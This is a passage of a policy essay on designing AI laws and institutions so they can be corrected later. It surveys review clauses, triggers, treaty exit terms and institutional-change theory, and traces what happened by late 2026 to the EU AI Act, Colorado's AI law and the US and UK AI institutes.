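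Stable funding lets staff stay long enough to learn the job and makes it harder for a hostile government to weaken the agency by cutting its budget. It also makes a bad agency harder to reform, because the legislature has less power to demand changes through the annual budget. Funding for several years at a time might be a reasonable compromise, but a period that suits a road-safety agency may be too long for an AI regulator.

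Scheduled reviews put a law's flaws on the agenda even without a scandal. Unlike a sunset clause, a review clause leaves the law in force if legislators do nothing. Reviews take staff time and give lobbyists a regular chance to ask for weaker rules. They are also of little use if nobody can act on them, as the members of the Biological Weapons Convention have found at their review conferences. Reviewers would probably achieve more if they had to draft specific changes and send them to a body that could adopt them by a set date.

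### Rules that wait for a trigger

A legislature can also pass a rule now that takes effect only if a specified condition is met later. Skladany, in *Adaptive AI Laws*, recommends hard triggers, which bring in a rule all at once, and sliding scales, which tighten it gradually. He worries, for example, that companies train models on information about people's psychological weaknesses, which could make the models very good at manipulation. A sliding scale could ban more of this training data as models improve, while a trigger could ban all of it once a model reached a set benchmark. Skladany thinks companies would also benefit because they would know in advance which rules were coming.

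Several AI companies have already made voluntary promises of this kind, such as adding safeguards if a model becomes able to help a novice build a weapon of mass destruction. Skladany thinks the promises fall short because they don't bind every company, carry no penalties, and let each company decide which precautions are sufficient.

Triggers, which bring a rule into force when a set condition is met, have a political advantage for people who expect to need stricter rules. Normally these people need every veto player to agree to a change, but once a trigger is in the law, their opponents need that agreement to stop the rule from taking effect. Companies may also fight less hard against a rule that might never apply to them.

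Legislators who write conditional rules have to guess which events will matter, and Winter and Bullock, who favor such rules, think governments are terrible at that kind of prediction. Someone must also decide whether the condition has been met. If companies run the tests, they may choose easy ones. If an agency runs them, a government that dislikes the rule can leave the tests undone. A legislature can also repeal the rule before it applies.

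### Treaties that members can change or leave

If every member must consent to a change in a treaty, one member can block any improvement. The Montreal Protocol avoided this for chemicals already on its list by letting a two-thirds majority bind everyone. But a government that could lose such a vote may refuse to join, so negotiators often offer other reassurances.

In *The Continent of International Law*, Koremenos (2016) studied a random sample of treaties registered with the United Nations. She found that states usually choose terms to suit the problem they face. Powerful states may ask for extra votes, and states worried about an uncertain outcome usually keep the option to renegotiate or leave. The typical agreement lasts for a fixed period and has a withdrawal clause, but it has no escape clause, which would let a member temporarily suspend some of its duties. Fixed periods are more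 common in economic agreements (more than 80%) than in environmental ones (just over half).

In *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, Koremenos (2005) concluded that states use fixed terms more when they face more uncertainty and dislike risk more, and less when such terms are more burdensome. Koremenos (2019) argues that a fixed term can make a promise credible, even though it might look like a lack of commitment. Other governments may believe a country's promise to limit its AI development for five years but not a promise to limit it forever. She also expects states to break an agreement less often if its design allows for uncertainty (*Flexibility provisions in the design of international law*, 2016).

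In *Flexibility in International Agreements*, the legal scholar Helfer compares exit clauses to insurance policies. If leaving is too easy, members may quit whenever the treaty becomes inconvenient, and the others will hesitate to spend money on complying. If leaving is too hard, governments may never sign, or may break the rules when costs rise. He cites a sample of 142 treaties, 60% of which had an exit clause. The most common kind requires six or twelve months' notice, and the large majority of exit clauses don't require a reason.

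This research shows how flexibility helps governments reach a first agreement, but it covers reform less. A country that withdraws reduces its own duties without improving the rules for the remaining members. It could threaten to leave unless they made the treaty stricter, but another country could use the same threat to get weaker rules. In an AI treaty, six months' notice might also leave the others little time to respond if the departing country was about to train a much more powerful model.

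Koremenos also gives a rare direct comparison of new and amended treaties. In 2013, 500 agreements entered into force and governments modified another 248, even though tens of thousands already existed. These figures don't suggest that governments constantly improve the treaties they have. They also don't show that modifying a treaty is harder than making a new one, because most old treaties may have needed no change and many new ones deal with small, routine matters.

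### Four ways institutions change

Britain's House of Lords shows how far an institution can change without anyone abolishing it. As Mahoney and Thelen (2009), in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, explain, the early Labour Party wanted to get rid of the chamber. Instead, governments reduced its powers in 1911, added members appointed for life in 1958 and removed most of the hereditary members around 2000. Mahoney and Thelen distinguish four ways in which institutions change:

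- In layering, people add new rules beside or on top of the old ones. European conservatives could not dismantle public pensions, but they managed to add voluntary private ones alongside.
- In conversion, people put old rules to new uses. The wording stays the same, but officials or courts interpret it differently.
- In drift, people leave the rules alone while the world changes around them. Japan's ruling party kept its advantage partly by not moving parliamentary seats to the growing cities.
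- In displacement, people replace the old rules, either suddenly or little by little.

Which of these is likely depends on whether defenders of the existing rules have strong means of blocking change and on how much discretion officials have in interpreting and enforcing the rules.

| | Officials have little discretion | Officials have a lot of discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders can easily block change | Layering | Drift |
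| Defenders can't easily block change | Displacement | Conversion |

A federal AI law with detailed rules would probably belong in the top left. Congress would struggle to rewrite it, but states could add their own laws if it didn't pre-empt them, and Congress might set up another body beside the existing one. Broad delegation gives officials more discretion, which makes conversion likely under a united government. The Biden administration made a mild attempt at conversion when it based its reporting rule on an old power over industry. Majority voting in a treaty makes displacement easier because no single member can block a change.

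Reviews and triggers are mainly defences against drift. Mahoney and Thelen's table is less convincing on drift, because they expect little of it where officials have little discretion. A fixed computing threshold leaves officials almost no discretion, but it may still lose its effect within a couple of years as training becomes more efficient. In AI, drift may be the biggest risk to the most rigid laws.

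The best evidence that discretion can make up for a weak first law is the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which Congress created in the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The proposal nearly failed, and Congress made the commission weak more or less deliberately. Its officials then worked with civil rights groups to bring cases, and courts interpreted the law broadly. Mahoney and Thelen, citing the political scientist Robert Lieberman, say this turned a weak rule into one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world. Congress did not have to pass a stronger law first, which is what people who want to build institutions early hope for.

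### Features that help both sides

The same kind of discretion can weaken a law. Mahoney and Thelen report that, under the same laws, American workplace safety and union organising have gone very differently under different presidents, depending on how vigorously officials enforced those laws and whom the president appointed to the labour board.

Industry can also exploit vague wording. In 1982 France's Socialist government passed the Auroux laws to strengthen trade unions and collective bargaining. Employers used ambiguities to set up their own forms of worker representation, which competed with the unions and weakened them further. Legislators had written in some of the ambiguity because the coalition behind the laws disagreed about its goals. A first AI law will probably need similar compromises to pass.

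Making a rule hard to change can also have unplanned effects. Franklin Roosevelt chose to pay for American Social Security from contributions partly to stop populists from expanding it recklessly. Decades later, when that threat had passed, the same funding method protected the programme from conservatives who wanted to cut it.

In the two-period example, suppose the first law does neither good nor harm. A feature that raises the chance of good rules by ten percentage points is then worth nothing if it also raises the chance of equally large damage by ten points. Legislators might try to avoid this by making a power work in only one direction, so that an agency could lower a computing threshold but not raise it. Then, as computing got cheaper, more and more harmless models would pass the threshold, and the agency could not raise it to exempt them, even if that were the improvement needed.

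Whether a design feature is worth having depends partly on who will control it later. Companies will lobby the regulator every year, while public interest is likely to rise after a scandal and then fade. That gives industry an advantage wherever an agency can change rules quietly. Requiring the agency to give public notice and publish its reasons reduces this advantage but also slows the agency down.

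### When clear procedures help insiders

Records, standard procedures and audits let outsiders see what officials are doing, but they can also help a government that wants to escape legal limits. Peterson (2026) uses a mathematical model to show how this can happen in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*. He is writing about governments that use AI for their own administrative decisions, not about regulating AI companies. But he says that standardised procedures of many kinds can create the same problem, and an AI regulator would have plenty of them.

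The model has three stages:

1. Legislators and others set up safeguards, such as independent reviewers and quick ways to reverse a bad decision. These are slow to change.
2. Officials under pressure to save money decide how many decisions to put through an AI system and how far to standardise its checks. The checks either pass a proposed action or flag it.
3. A new government takes over. There is some chance that its leader is an autocrat who will try to undermine the constitutional limits on the government.

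A leader can abuse power openly, by breaking the law, or quietly, by working in areas where the law is unclear. Standard checks and good records make open abuse easier to catch. But the checks also produce predictable results, so the leader's staff can draft an action, see whether it passes, revise it and try again. Human officials are less predictable, and some may refuse to cooperate or may talk to journalists.

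In Peterson's main version, the chance that quiet abuse succeeds is

1 − e^−(a + bxs),

where x is the share of decisions that go through the system and s is how standardised the checks are, from 0 to 1. The baseline risk without a standardised system is a, and b measures how easily insiders can exploit the system. Better safeguards reduce both.

As an illustration with invented numbers, let a = 0.05, b = 1 and x = 0.5, so that half of all decisions go through the system. Suppose also that the chance of successful open abuse is 0.6 × (1 − s)², which falls quickly at first and then more slowly. If an autocrat takes office, the chances are:

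| Standardisation (s) | Open abuse succeeds | Quiet abuse succeeds | At least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 5% | 62% |
| 0.3 | 29% | 18% | 42% |
| 0.6 | 10% | 30% | 36% |
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 42% |

Some standardisation helps a great deal because it makes open abuse much harder. Beyond about 0.6, further standardisation helps the insiders more than it helps the people checking on them. Peterson proves that, under his assumptions, the effect can reverse at most once. If stronger safeguards halved b, the turning point in this example would move to about 0.8, and the total risk under full standardisation would fall from 42% to 26%.

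In the model, a temporary crisis can also do lasting damage. Pressure to cut costs can lead a government to expand the system faster than it builds safeguards. After the pressure passes, a later government that wants to repair the system may undo only part of the expansion, because rebuilding procedures that people already depend on is expensive.

Peterson separates features that help overseers see what happened, which reduce the risk, from features that make approval predictable for insiders, which increase it. Reforms often include both. He doesn't recommend keeping fewer records. His safeguards are meant to preserve what overseers can see while limiting the risk from predictable approval. They would restrict how many versions of a proposal political leaders can submit, separate the reviewers from the people who carry out the policy, and make it quick to challenge and reverse an action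 that should not have passed.

The model uses no data, and its result depends on clearer procedures leaving plenty of legal grey area. Peterson concedes that the reversal can disappear if the procedures shrink that area fast enough. The concern is still plausible, and it applies to Winter and Bullock's suggestion that governments should use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. Such a requirement could do a lot to prevent open abuse but would do less against quiet abuse, because the orders would look legal.

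Regulated companies could learn in the same way as Peterson's insiders. A developer that submits safety plans to the same reviewers year after year will learn what satisfies them, whether or not that makes its models safer. An agency could change its tests without warning or bring in new reviewers, but companies would then find it harder to plan, and the new reviewers might be weaker and easier to persuade.

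### Who benefits from each feature

| Feature | What it makes easier | For whom | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated power to update definitions | Changing a rule without a new statute | The agency and whoever controls it | The agency never uses it, courts limit it, or a hostile government loosens the definition |
| Reporting and whistleblower channels | Finding out what the rules miss | Officials and legislators | They cover only violations of existing rules, or too few employees |
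| Expert staff and stable funding | Understanding reports and drafting repairs | The agency and later legislators | Industry captures the staff, or the funding protects a bad agency |
| Scheduled reviews | Raising a law's flaws without a scandal | Reformers and lobbyists | Nobody has the power to act on the findings |
| Triggers | Bringing in stricter rules without another vote | People who expect to need them | Legislators choose the wrong condition, nobody tests for it, or opponents repeal the rule first |
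| Majority amendment of treaties | Changing the rules over objections | The majority, whatever it wants | Countries refuse to join, or the majority weakens the treaty |
| Fixed terms and exit clauses | Signing a first agreement | Governments unsure of the benefits | Members leave when compliance becomes expensive |
| Standard, recorded procedures | Catching open abuse | Courts, auditors and the public | Insiders and companies learn what passes |

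## What has happened to the first AI laws and bodies

By early December 2026, legislators had amended the EU's AI Act and replaced Colorado's, a new US president had revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI, and the American and British testing institutes had new names and narrower missions. This record covers only two or three years, but it is the most direct evidence about whether AI rules are easier to change than to create, and about which way they tend to change.

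### Europe amends its AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, adopted it in June 2024. Its duties start in stages, and the heaviest ones apply to "high-risk" systems. A system can count as high-risk because of its use, such as ranking job applicants, or because it is a safety part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. The rules for the first group were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for the second a year later.

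Companies can't easily meet these duties until other bodies have done their part. European standards organisations have to write technical standards so that a maker of hiring software, for example, knows which tests are good enough. Each member state has to appoint authorities to supervise companies and approve the firms that certify products. Both tasks were late, and according to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the delays had made compliance more burdensome than expected and could jeopardise the start of the rules.

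On 19 November 2025 the Commission published the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to several digital laws, including the rules on AI, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Pinsent Masons says the delay to the high-risk rules was meant to give officials time to produce standards, tools and guidelines. The Commission first proposed starting the rules once these were ready, and no later than 2 December 2027 for one group and 2 August 2028 for the other. Parliament and the Council fixed those as the start dates. This gave companies more certainty, but the rules can no longer start sooner if the standards are finished early.

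The amendments went through the ordinary legislative procedure, as the original act had. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), members voted on their own changes on 26 March 2026 and on 16 June approved the text agreed with the Council. The amendments took effect on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk rules would have started. They were the first formal amendments to the act, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

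| Subject | Original act | After the amendments | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems that are high-risk because of their use | Rules start 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | Delayed 16 months |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | Rules start 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | Delayed 12 months |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies do their best to ensure a sufficient level | Companies take steps to support it, with no set level | Weakened |
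| AI in machinery | High-risk rules apply directly | The Commission writes matching requirements into machinery law by August 2028 | Depends on what the Commission writes |
| AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | No specific ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 | Strengthened |
| The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator | Supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying model | Also covers companies in the same group and AI in the largest online platforms, with detailed enforcement powers | Strengthened |
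| General-purpose models | Duties start 2 August 2025 | Same date | Unchanged |

The ban on sexual images is the clearest improvement because it deals with a harm that the first version of the act missed. The Commission had not proposed it, but "nudification" apps had spread since legislators wrote the act. The ban covers systems designed to make such images, as well as systems that lack reasonable safeguards and can predictably be made to produce them. The act requires regular reviews of its list of banned practices, and legislators added this ban in much less time than the original act had taken.

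The AI Office also gained powers over the companies whose AI systems it supervises. Its staff can enter their premises, copy records and question employees. It can impose fines, and daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily income or turnover until the company cooperates. If a national authority suspects one of these companies of breaking the rules, the office has four months to say whether it will act. Lawmakers added that the Commission should give the office enough permanent expert staff, but they left the funding to the normal budget process.

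The Commission can still change the 10^25 threshold for general-purpose models. This power lasts five years at a time and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. Either can block a particular change within three months, or six if one of them asks for an extension. The Commission has lost a few smaller powers, such as approving codes of practice through an implementing act.

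### Was the European delay a correction or a loss?

People who think legislators corrected a flaw can point to the missing standards. In 2024, lawmakers had to pick a date without knowing when the standards would be ready. If they had kept it, companies would have had to guess how to comply, and some countries would have had no working authority to ask. Officials learned this from applying the earlier parts of the act, and legislators responded in under eight months. The high-risk duties mostly stayed in place. People who want to build institutions early predict roughly this kind of correction, and it happened in a union of 27 countries where passing any law is slow.

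People who think Europeans lost protection can point out that an applicant rejected by a faulty hiring tool in early 2027 will have fewer rights than the original act promised. Companies that prepared on time gained nothing from it and ended up worse off than those that waited. Standards organisations and governments also learned that legislators may move a deadline if enough of them miss it.

The exemption for older systems prolongs the loss. High-risk rules don't apply to systems already on the market when the rules take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. A company that first sells a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling the same design for years without meeting the rules. Under the original dates, it would have had to comply from the first sale. The amended text also clarifies that one unit sold before the deadline exempts every later unit of the same model.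 Only systems intended for public authorities have a final compliance date, 2 August 2030. The American chemicals act of 1976 had a similar exemption.

Companies needed more time because the standards were late, but that doesn't justify exempting systems sold during the extra 16 months from the rules afterwards. Legislators could have postponed the duties and still required those systems to comply by a later date, as they did for public authorities. The exemption may matter less in practice than it appears to, because AI companies often redesign their products and a significant redesign ends it. The delay therefore seems a reasonable correction, while the wider exemption is a loss, though perhaps a temporary one for most products.

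### Colorado replaces its law before it starts

Colorado passed its AI law much faster than Europe passed its own. The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) records that a senator introduced the bill on 10 April 2024 and that Governor Jared Polis signed it on 17 May. The act covered AI systems that play a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and loans. From 1 February 2026, companies that developed or used these systems would have had to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by the systems. Companies could generally show reasonable care by following listed steps, which for those using the systems included a risk management programme, an impact assessment and a yearly review.

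Polis signed the bill with reservations and urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, Workforce Bulletin reported. This is close to what advocates of building early recommend. The act had some flexibility, since the attorney general could write rules to implement it, but the attorney general couldn't remove the duty of care, which many opponents objected to most.

Reform was harder than Polis had hoped. Attempts to amend the act failed in the regular session of 2025, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by EPIC, a privacy group that supported stronger rules. Polis then called a special session, partly to reconsider the act. Legislators discussed several bills but agreed only on a new start date, Government Technology reported. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* moved the start from 1 February to 30 June 2026.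 The bill went from introduction to signature in three days, according to the dates in Plural Policy's *Increase Transparency for Algorithmic Systems* (2025). Consumer advocates complained that the delay would reward "intransigence" in their negotiations with companies.

In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was challenging the act in court. The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April, the first time the federal government had tried to strike down a state AI law. It argued that the act's provisions on diversity violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Three days later a judge granted a joint request to suspend enforcement, according to LawFuel. Legislators introduced a replacement bill on 1 May, and Polis signed it on 14 May.

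The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) describes a narrower law, which starts on 1 January 2027. Companies must tell people when they use automated decision-making technology in an important decision and, if the outcome is bad for the person, explain the technology's role within 30 days. People can correct false personal data and ask for a human review, as the 2024 act would have allowed. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) explains that the new law drops the general duty to avoid discrimination. EPIC objected that the bill removed many important safety and testing requirements.

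People can reasonably disagree about whether this was a reform. Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored the 2024 act, the postponement and the replacement, called his first law "pretty aggressive" and told CBS News (2026) that he may have been "a little bit ahead of my time". A bipartisan committee had recommended the changes. Someone who thinks the first law was too burdensome can say that Colorado repaired it in two years, with more support than the original had. But the 2024 duties never applied, so companies and consumers had no experience of them. Legislators knew what companies expected the act to cost, but nobody had evidence of how much discrimination it would prevent.

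### Biden's executive order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development and use of AI, on 30 October 2023. It gave federal agencies a long list of tasks and led to the proposed reporting rule for frontier models. President Trump revoked it less than 15 months later, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Revoking it did not require a vote in Congress.

Some of what the order set up continued without it. The order had led agencies to appoint chief AI officers, and the White House budget office kept those positions when it replaced Biden's guidance on the government's use of AI in April 2025. The institute for testing AI models also continued. But officials never finished the reporting rule, which would have placed a new duty on companies.

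A president can restore parts of an earlier policy as quickly as another president ended them, and Trump's June 2026 order on voluntary testing could be revoked just as quickly. The Gottheimer–Lawler bill would put compulsory reviews in a statute, which a later president couldn't revoke alone. MeriTalk reports that the government would have 30 days to finish a review, with a possible 30-day extension. If it missed the deadline, the company could release the model anyway. A president who disliked the reviews could therefore weaken them without changing the law, by leaving the reviewers short of staff.

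### The American and British institutes

Britain's Conservative government opened the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, building on a taskforce from earlier that year, and the Labour government that took office in July 2024 kept it. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime. They said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute kept its main work of testing advanced models.

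The US AI Safety Institute was set up at about the same time, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and kept it within NIST. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because the president prefers to call AI "super intelligence".

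Its mission changed more with its second name, CAISI, than with its third. CAISI's instructions emphasised voluntary agreements with companies and tests for "demonstrable" dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. They also included assessing foreign models and opposing burdensome regulation by other governments. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists much the same tasks, with "SI" in place of "AI".

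The center's staffing and funding have mattered more than its name. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, the center receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart gets. That is also about 12% of what Watney thinks it needs. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. By August members of Congress were asking why the center had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. OpenAI had already urged policymakers to give the center more money and support.

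The center may also be moving closer to the White House. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked the center's staff to report informally to the White House. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior officials would move there. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the center's leaders needed to be closer to decisions about AI. Critics worry that the administration might alter or suppress inconvenient findings. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and money.

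In 2024 committees in both chambers of Congress approved bills to authorise the institute in law, but neither bill passed, so its supporters have had to rely on each administration's goodwill. The center outlasted the presidency that created it, which counts in favour of building early. But Winter and Bullock want an institution whose experts can advise the government on new rules, and a center without a permanent director or regular publications can do much less of that.

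### Agreements between countries

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the EU. Its convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, the first binding treaty on AI, opened for signature on 5 September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU signed that day. Signing doesn't bind a country to the full terms, and the treaty takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members.

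The convention's rules are weak and hard to change, a combination that the argument for building early warns against. Each party decides whether to apply the convention's duties directly to private companies or to address them in some other way, and parties don't have to apply it to national security. An amendment needs the approval of the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers and then the acceptance of every party. A conference of the parties will meet regularly and can recommend changes, but any one party could block them. Nobody has yet amended the convention, so it offers no evidence about how well the procedure works.

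The United Nations chose bodies that produce information rather than rules. On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly agreed, without a vote, to create a scientific panel and a regular global dialogue on AI. The panel's 40 members serve for three years and write a yearly report meant to inform governments without telling them what to do. The resolution scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. The United States voted against the panel's appointment in February 2026, six months after letting the resolution pass by consensus. Its vote didn't stop the panel, because no country has a veto in the General Assembly.

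The Secretary-General has since called for a broader framework with independent oversight. The existing panel could supply evidence for it, which is one benefit that supporters of building early expect. But a binding treaty would need the consent of governments that are free to ignore the panel.

Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) lists France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among them. The signers promised outside tests "where appropriate" and said they would share warnings about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Signers can drop these promises more easily than a country can leave a treaty, and as of early December they have had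 hardly any time to keep or break them.

### Comparing the cases

| Law, order or body | First version | Later change, and how | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Statute, June 2024 | Amended July 2026, by the same procedure as the original act | Some duties delayed or eased, others added, and a stronger regulator |
| Colorado AI Act | Statute, May 2024 | Postponed August 2025 and replaced May 2026, by new statutes | Ended before its duties started, with a weaker law in its place |
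| California SB 53 | Statute, September 2025 | None | Unchanged, with proposals to strengthen it |
| New York RAISE Act | Statute, December 2025 | Amended March 2026, by statute | Duties weakened and a new office added |
| US executive order | Presidential order, October 2023 | Revoked January 2025, by another order | Ended |
| US institute | Office within the Commerce Department, November 2023 | New mission in 2025 and new names in 2025 and 2026, by the administration | Kept, but weakened |
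| UK institute | Office within a government department, November 2023 | New name and mission February 2025, by ministers | Kept, with a narrower mission |
| Council of Europe convention | Treaty, opened for signature September 2024 | None | No amendments |
| UN panel and dialogue | General Assembly resolution, August 2025 | Members appointed February 2026, by vote | Set up as planned |
| Paris Call | Voluntary declaration, November 2026 | None | Too recent to judge |

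The bodies lasted better than the rules. Every institute, office and panel in these cases still existed in December 2026, while the executive order and Colorado's duty of care had ended and Europe's high-risk rules were late. New York's legislators weakened their law but added an office to it. This is some support for Winter and Bullock's strategy.

Many of the surviving bodies may have lasted because they threaten so few people. The American and British institutes rely largely on companies' cooperation, and the UN panel only writes reports. The EU's AI Office is the strongest evidence against that explanation, because it can fine companies and legislators gave it more power. Survival also doesn't guarantee usefulness. The American center, for example, could keep its name and budget line for decades while other people made the decisions it was set up to inform.

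Colorado's 2024 AI act lasted 727 days, compared with 448 for Biden's executive order. Agencies carried out many of the order's instructions, but the act's main duties never bound anyone. Governor Polis was in office throughout, and the act's original sponsor led its repeal. Only the order faced a hostile successor, so the comparison doesn't show how well an AI statute would survive one.

Amendment was generally quicker than first passage once legislators had agreed on what they wanted.

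| | First passage | Later changes |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | About 38 months from proposal to adoption | Under 8 months |
| Colorado AI Act | 37 days from introduction to signature, with final votes of 28–7 in the Senate and 41–22 in the House | 3 days for the postponement, and 13 days for the replacement, with votes of 34–1 and 57–6 |

Those figures leave out the time before a bill appears. Colorado's legislators first tried to revise their law in 2025 and succeeded only in May 2026, so by that measure reform took much longer than the five weeks it took to pass the act. The European amendments were also narrower than the original act, so one would expect them to take less time. The EU figures are still fairly good evidence for the premise that reform is easier, because the same institutions used the same procedure and had to settle some difficult disagreements.

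The changes mostly weakened or delayed the rules. All three statutes that legislators amended or replaced ended up with some lighter duties. In Europe, the law that brought the delay also banned nudification apps and gave the AI Office new powers, which may have helped each side accept the other's demands. Postponement seems to have been the easiest change, since Colorado's legislators could agree on a new date when they could agree on nothing else.

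People who thought Colorado's first AI law was too strict will see its replacement as successful reform, while those who want stronger rules will see a settlement that industry obtained before the original could be tested. Either way, Colorado may have more protection than it would have had with no first law. Virginia's legislature passed a similar bill in early 2025, but the governor vetoed it. Colorado's legislators already had a law with a start date, so they had to agree on a replacement or let the original take effect, unless the courts stopped it. That pressure probably helped keep rights to notice and human review in the new law.

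### Start dates, and the limits of the record

Legislators weakened New York's law, Colorado's law and Europe's high-risk rules before companies had to obey them. Coate and Morris's theory suggests that laws are easy to weaken at that stage because few auditors, compliance officers or consumers have much invested in duties that haven't started. Opponents can already estimate what those duties will cost. California's SB 53 took effect about three months after the governor signed it and has kept its duties so far.

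A shorter wait before a first law takes effect might help protect it, but California's law may have survived mainly because its duties were lighter than Colorado's or Europe's and companies could meet them sooner. If Europe had started its high-risk rules without standards, companies might have demanded even larger changes. It may be better to start a small part of a law early, as the EU did with its duties for general-purpose models, which the amendments left in place.

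With so few cases, any of these patterns could disappear after another year or two. The cases also influenced one another. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) links Colorado's rewrite to wider worries about overregulation, also evident in the Trump administration's efforts to override state laws and the EU's agreement to delay its rules. Both institutes changed their names and missions within months of Trump's return to office. The table's ten rows may all reflect one political shift, in which many governments became more worried about losing AI investment than about regulating too little.

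That shift may already be reversing in the United States. After the November elections, Democrats held 30 governorships, their first majority since 2011, according to Lau and colleagues, and many winning candidates had promised action on technology. If legislatures now strengthen the laws they recently relaxed, the direction of the first amendments will be better evidence of the politics of 2025 and early 2026 than of how amendment generally works. In Europe, the first postponed high-risk rules are due to start on 2 December 2027, but Parliament and the Council could postpone them again.

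## Will there be time and political power to correct AI rules later?

European legislators amended the AI Act two years after adopting it. Anyone who accepts a flawed AI law now is counting on a similar chance to correct it. That chance may not come, either because AI develops too fast for legislators to keep up or because AI companies become powerful enough to block changes they dislike.

### How far AI moves while a law changes

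METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks investigating how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In one year, Anthropic had made about two years' progress at the old rate. METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with the research.

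The table converts some legal timetables into the equivalent time at AI's old rate of progress. It assumes that each legal step will take as long next time and that AI will keep improving at the new rate.

| Step | Calendar time | Equivalent at the old rate |
|---|---|---|
| Passing the EU AI Act | 38 months | 72 months |
| Colorado's first AI law, from signature to replacement | 24 months | 46 months |
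| California's wait between recommendations on SB 53's definitions | 12 months | 23 months |
| Amending the EU AI Act | 8 months | 15 months |
| Objection period when the Commission changes the EU's computing threshold | 3 to 6 months | 6 to 11 months |

These are one company's benchmark scores, and faster progress on benchmarks doesn't mean dangers grow at the same speed. Still, even if the true rate is at the bottom of METR's interval, models would improve as much during an eight-month amendment as they did in a year at the old rate. Only the delegated power in the last row is much faster than an amendment, and the Commission has to draft the change before the objection period starts.

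Quick procedures also depend on officials knowing when to use them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR study of publicly released models, reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. An agency that has to tighten its rules when models reach a certain ability may find out late that they have.

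The right rules may change as well. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explains that the company supported transparency laws in 2025 because more detailed legislation might have imposed pointless duties while missing the main risks. By June he wanted the government to be able to block a model that outside testers found too dangerous, much as it can ground an unsafe aircraft. He also worried that policymakers' early steps were "at least a year out of step" with AI. In November he also called for a limit on how soon one model may help build the next. If Congress had enacted his 2025 advice and taken three years to revisit it, the law would have lagged well behind his own views.

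### What a short time does to the argument

A government with three months' warning can use only the staff, powers and information it already has, and Winter and Bullock expect an expert regulator to take years to build. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes how the US government acted without one. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally keep sensitive goods from going abroad, to make Anthropic suspend its newest models. The White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Officials lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations.

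Programmers who patch software in a hurry build up "technical debt", which makes later changes harder. Ramzanali and Lenhart think governments build up "regulatory debt" in the same way when they stretch laws written for other purposes. They want Congress to create an expert agency that would cover safety testing, competition and data protection. That would be far more work than writing the existing testing center into law, and Congress may not have time for it. The export controls also met the immediate need, so an old agency with broad powers can provide some of the emergency capacity that supporters of building early want from a new one.

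Less time also means fewer chances to fix a bad first version. Suppose, with invented numbers, that legislators get one real attempt a year. Each attempt has a 20% chance of producing good rules if a flawed institution already exists and a 10% chance if none does, which fits the view that creating an institution is harder than fixing one.

| Years available | Good rules if an institution exists | Good rules if none exists | Difference |
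|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% | 10 points |
| 3 | 49% | 27% | 22 points |
| 6 | 74% | 47% | 27 points |
| 10 | 89% | 65% | 24 points |
| 20 | 99% | 88% | 11 points |

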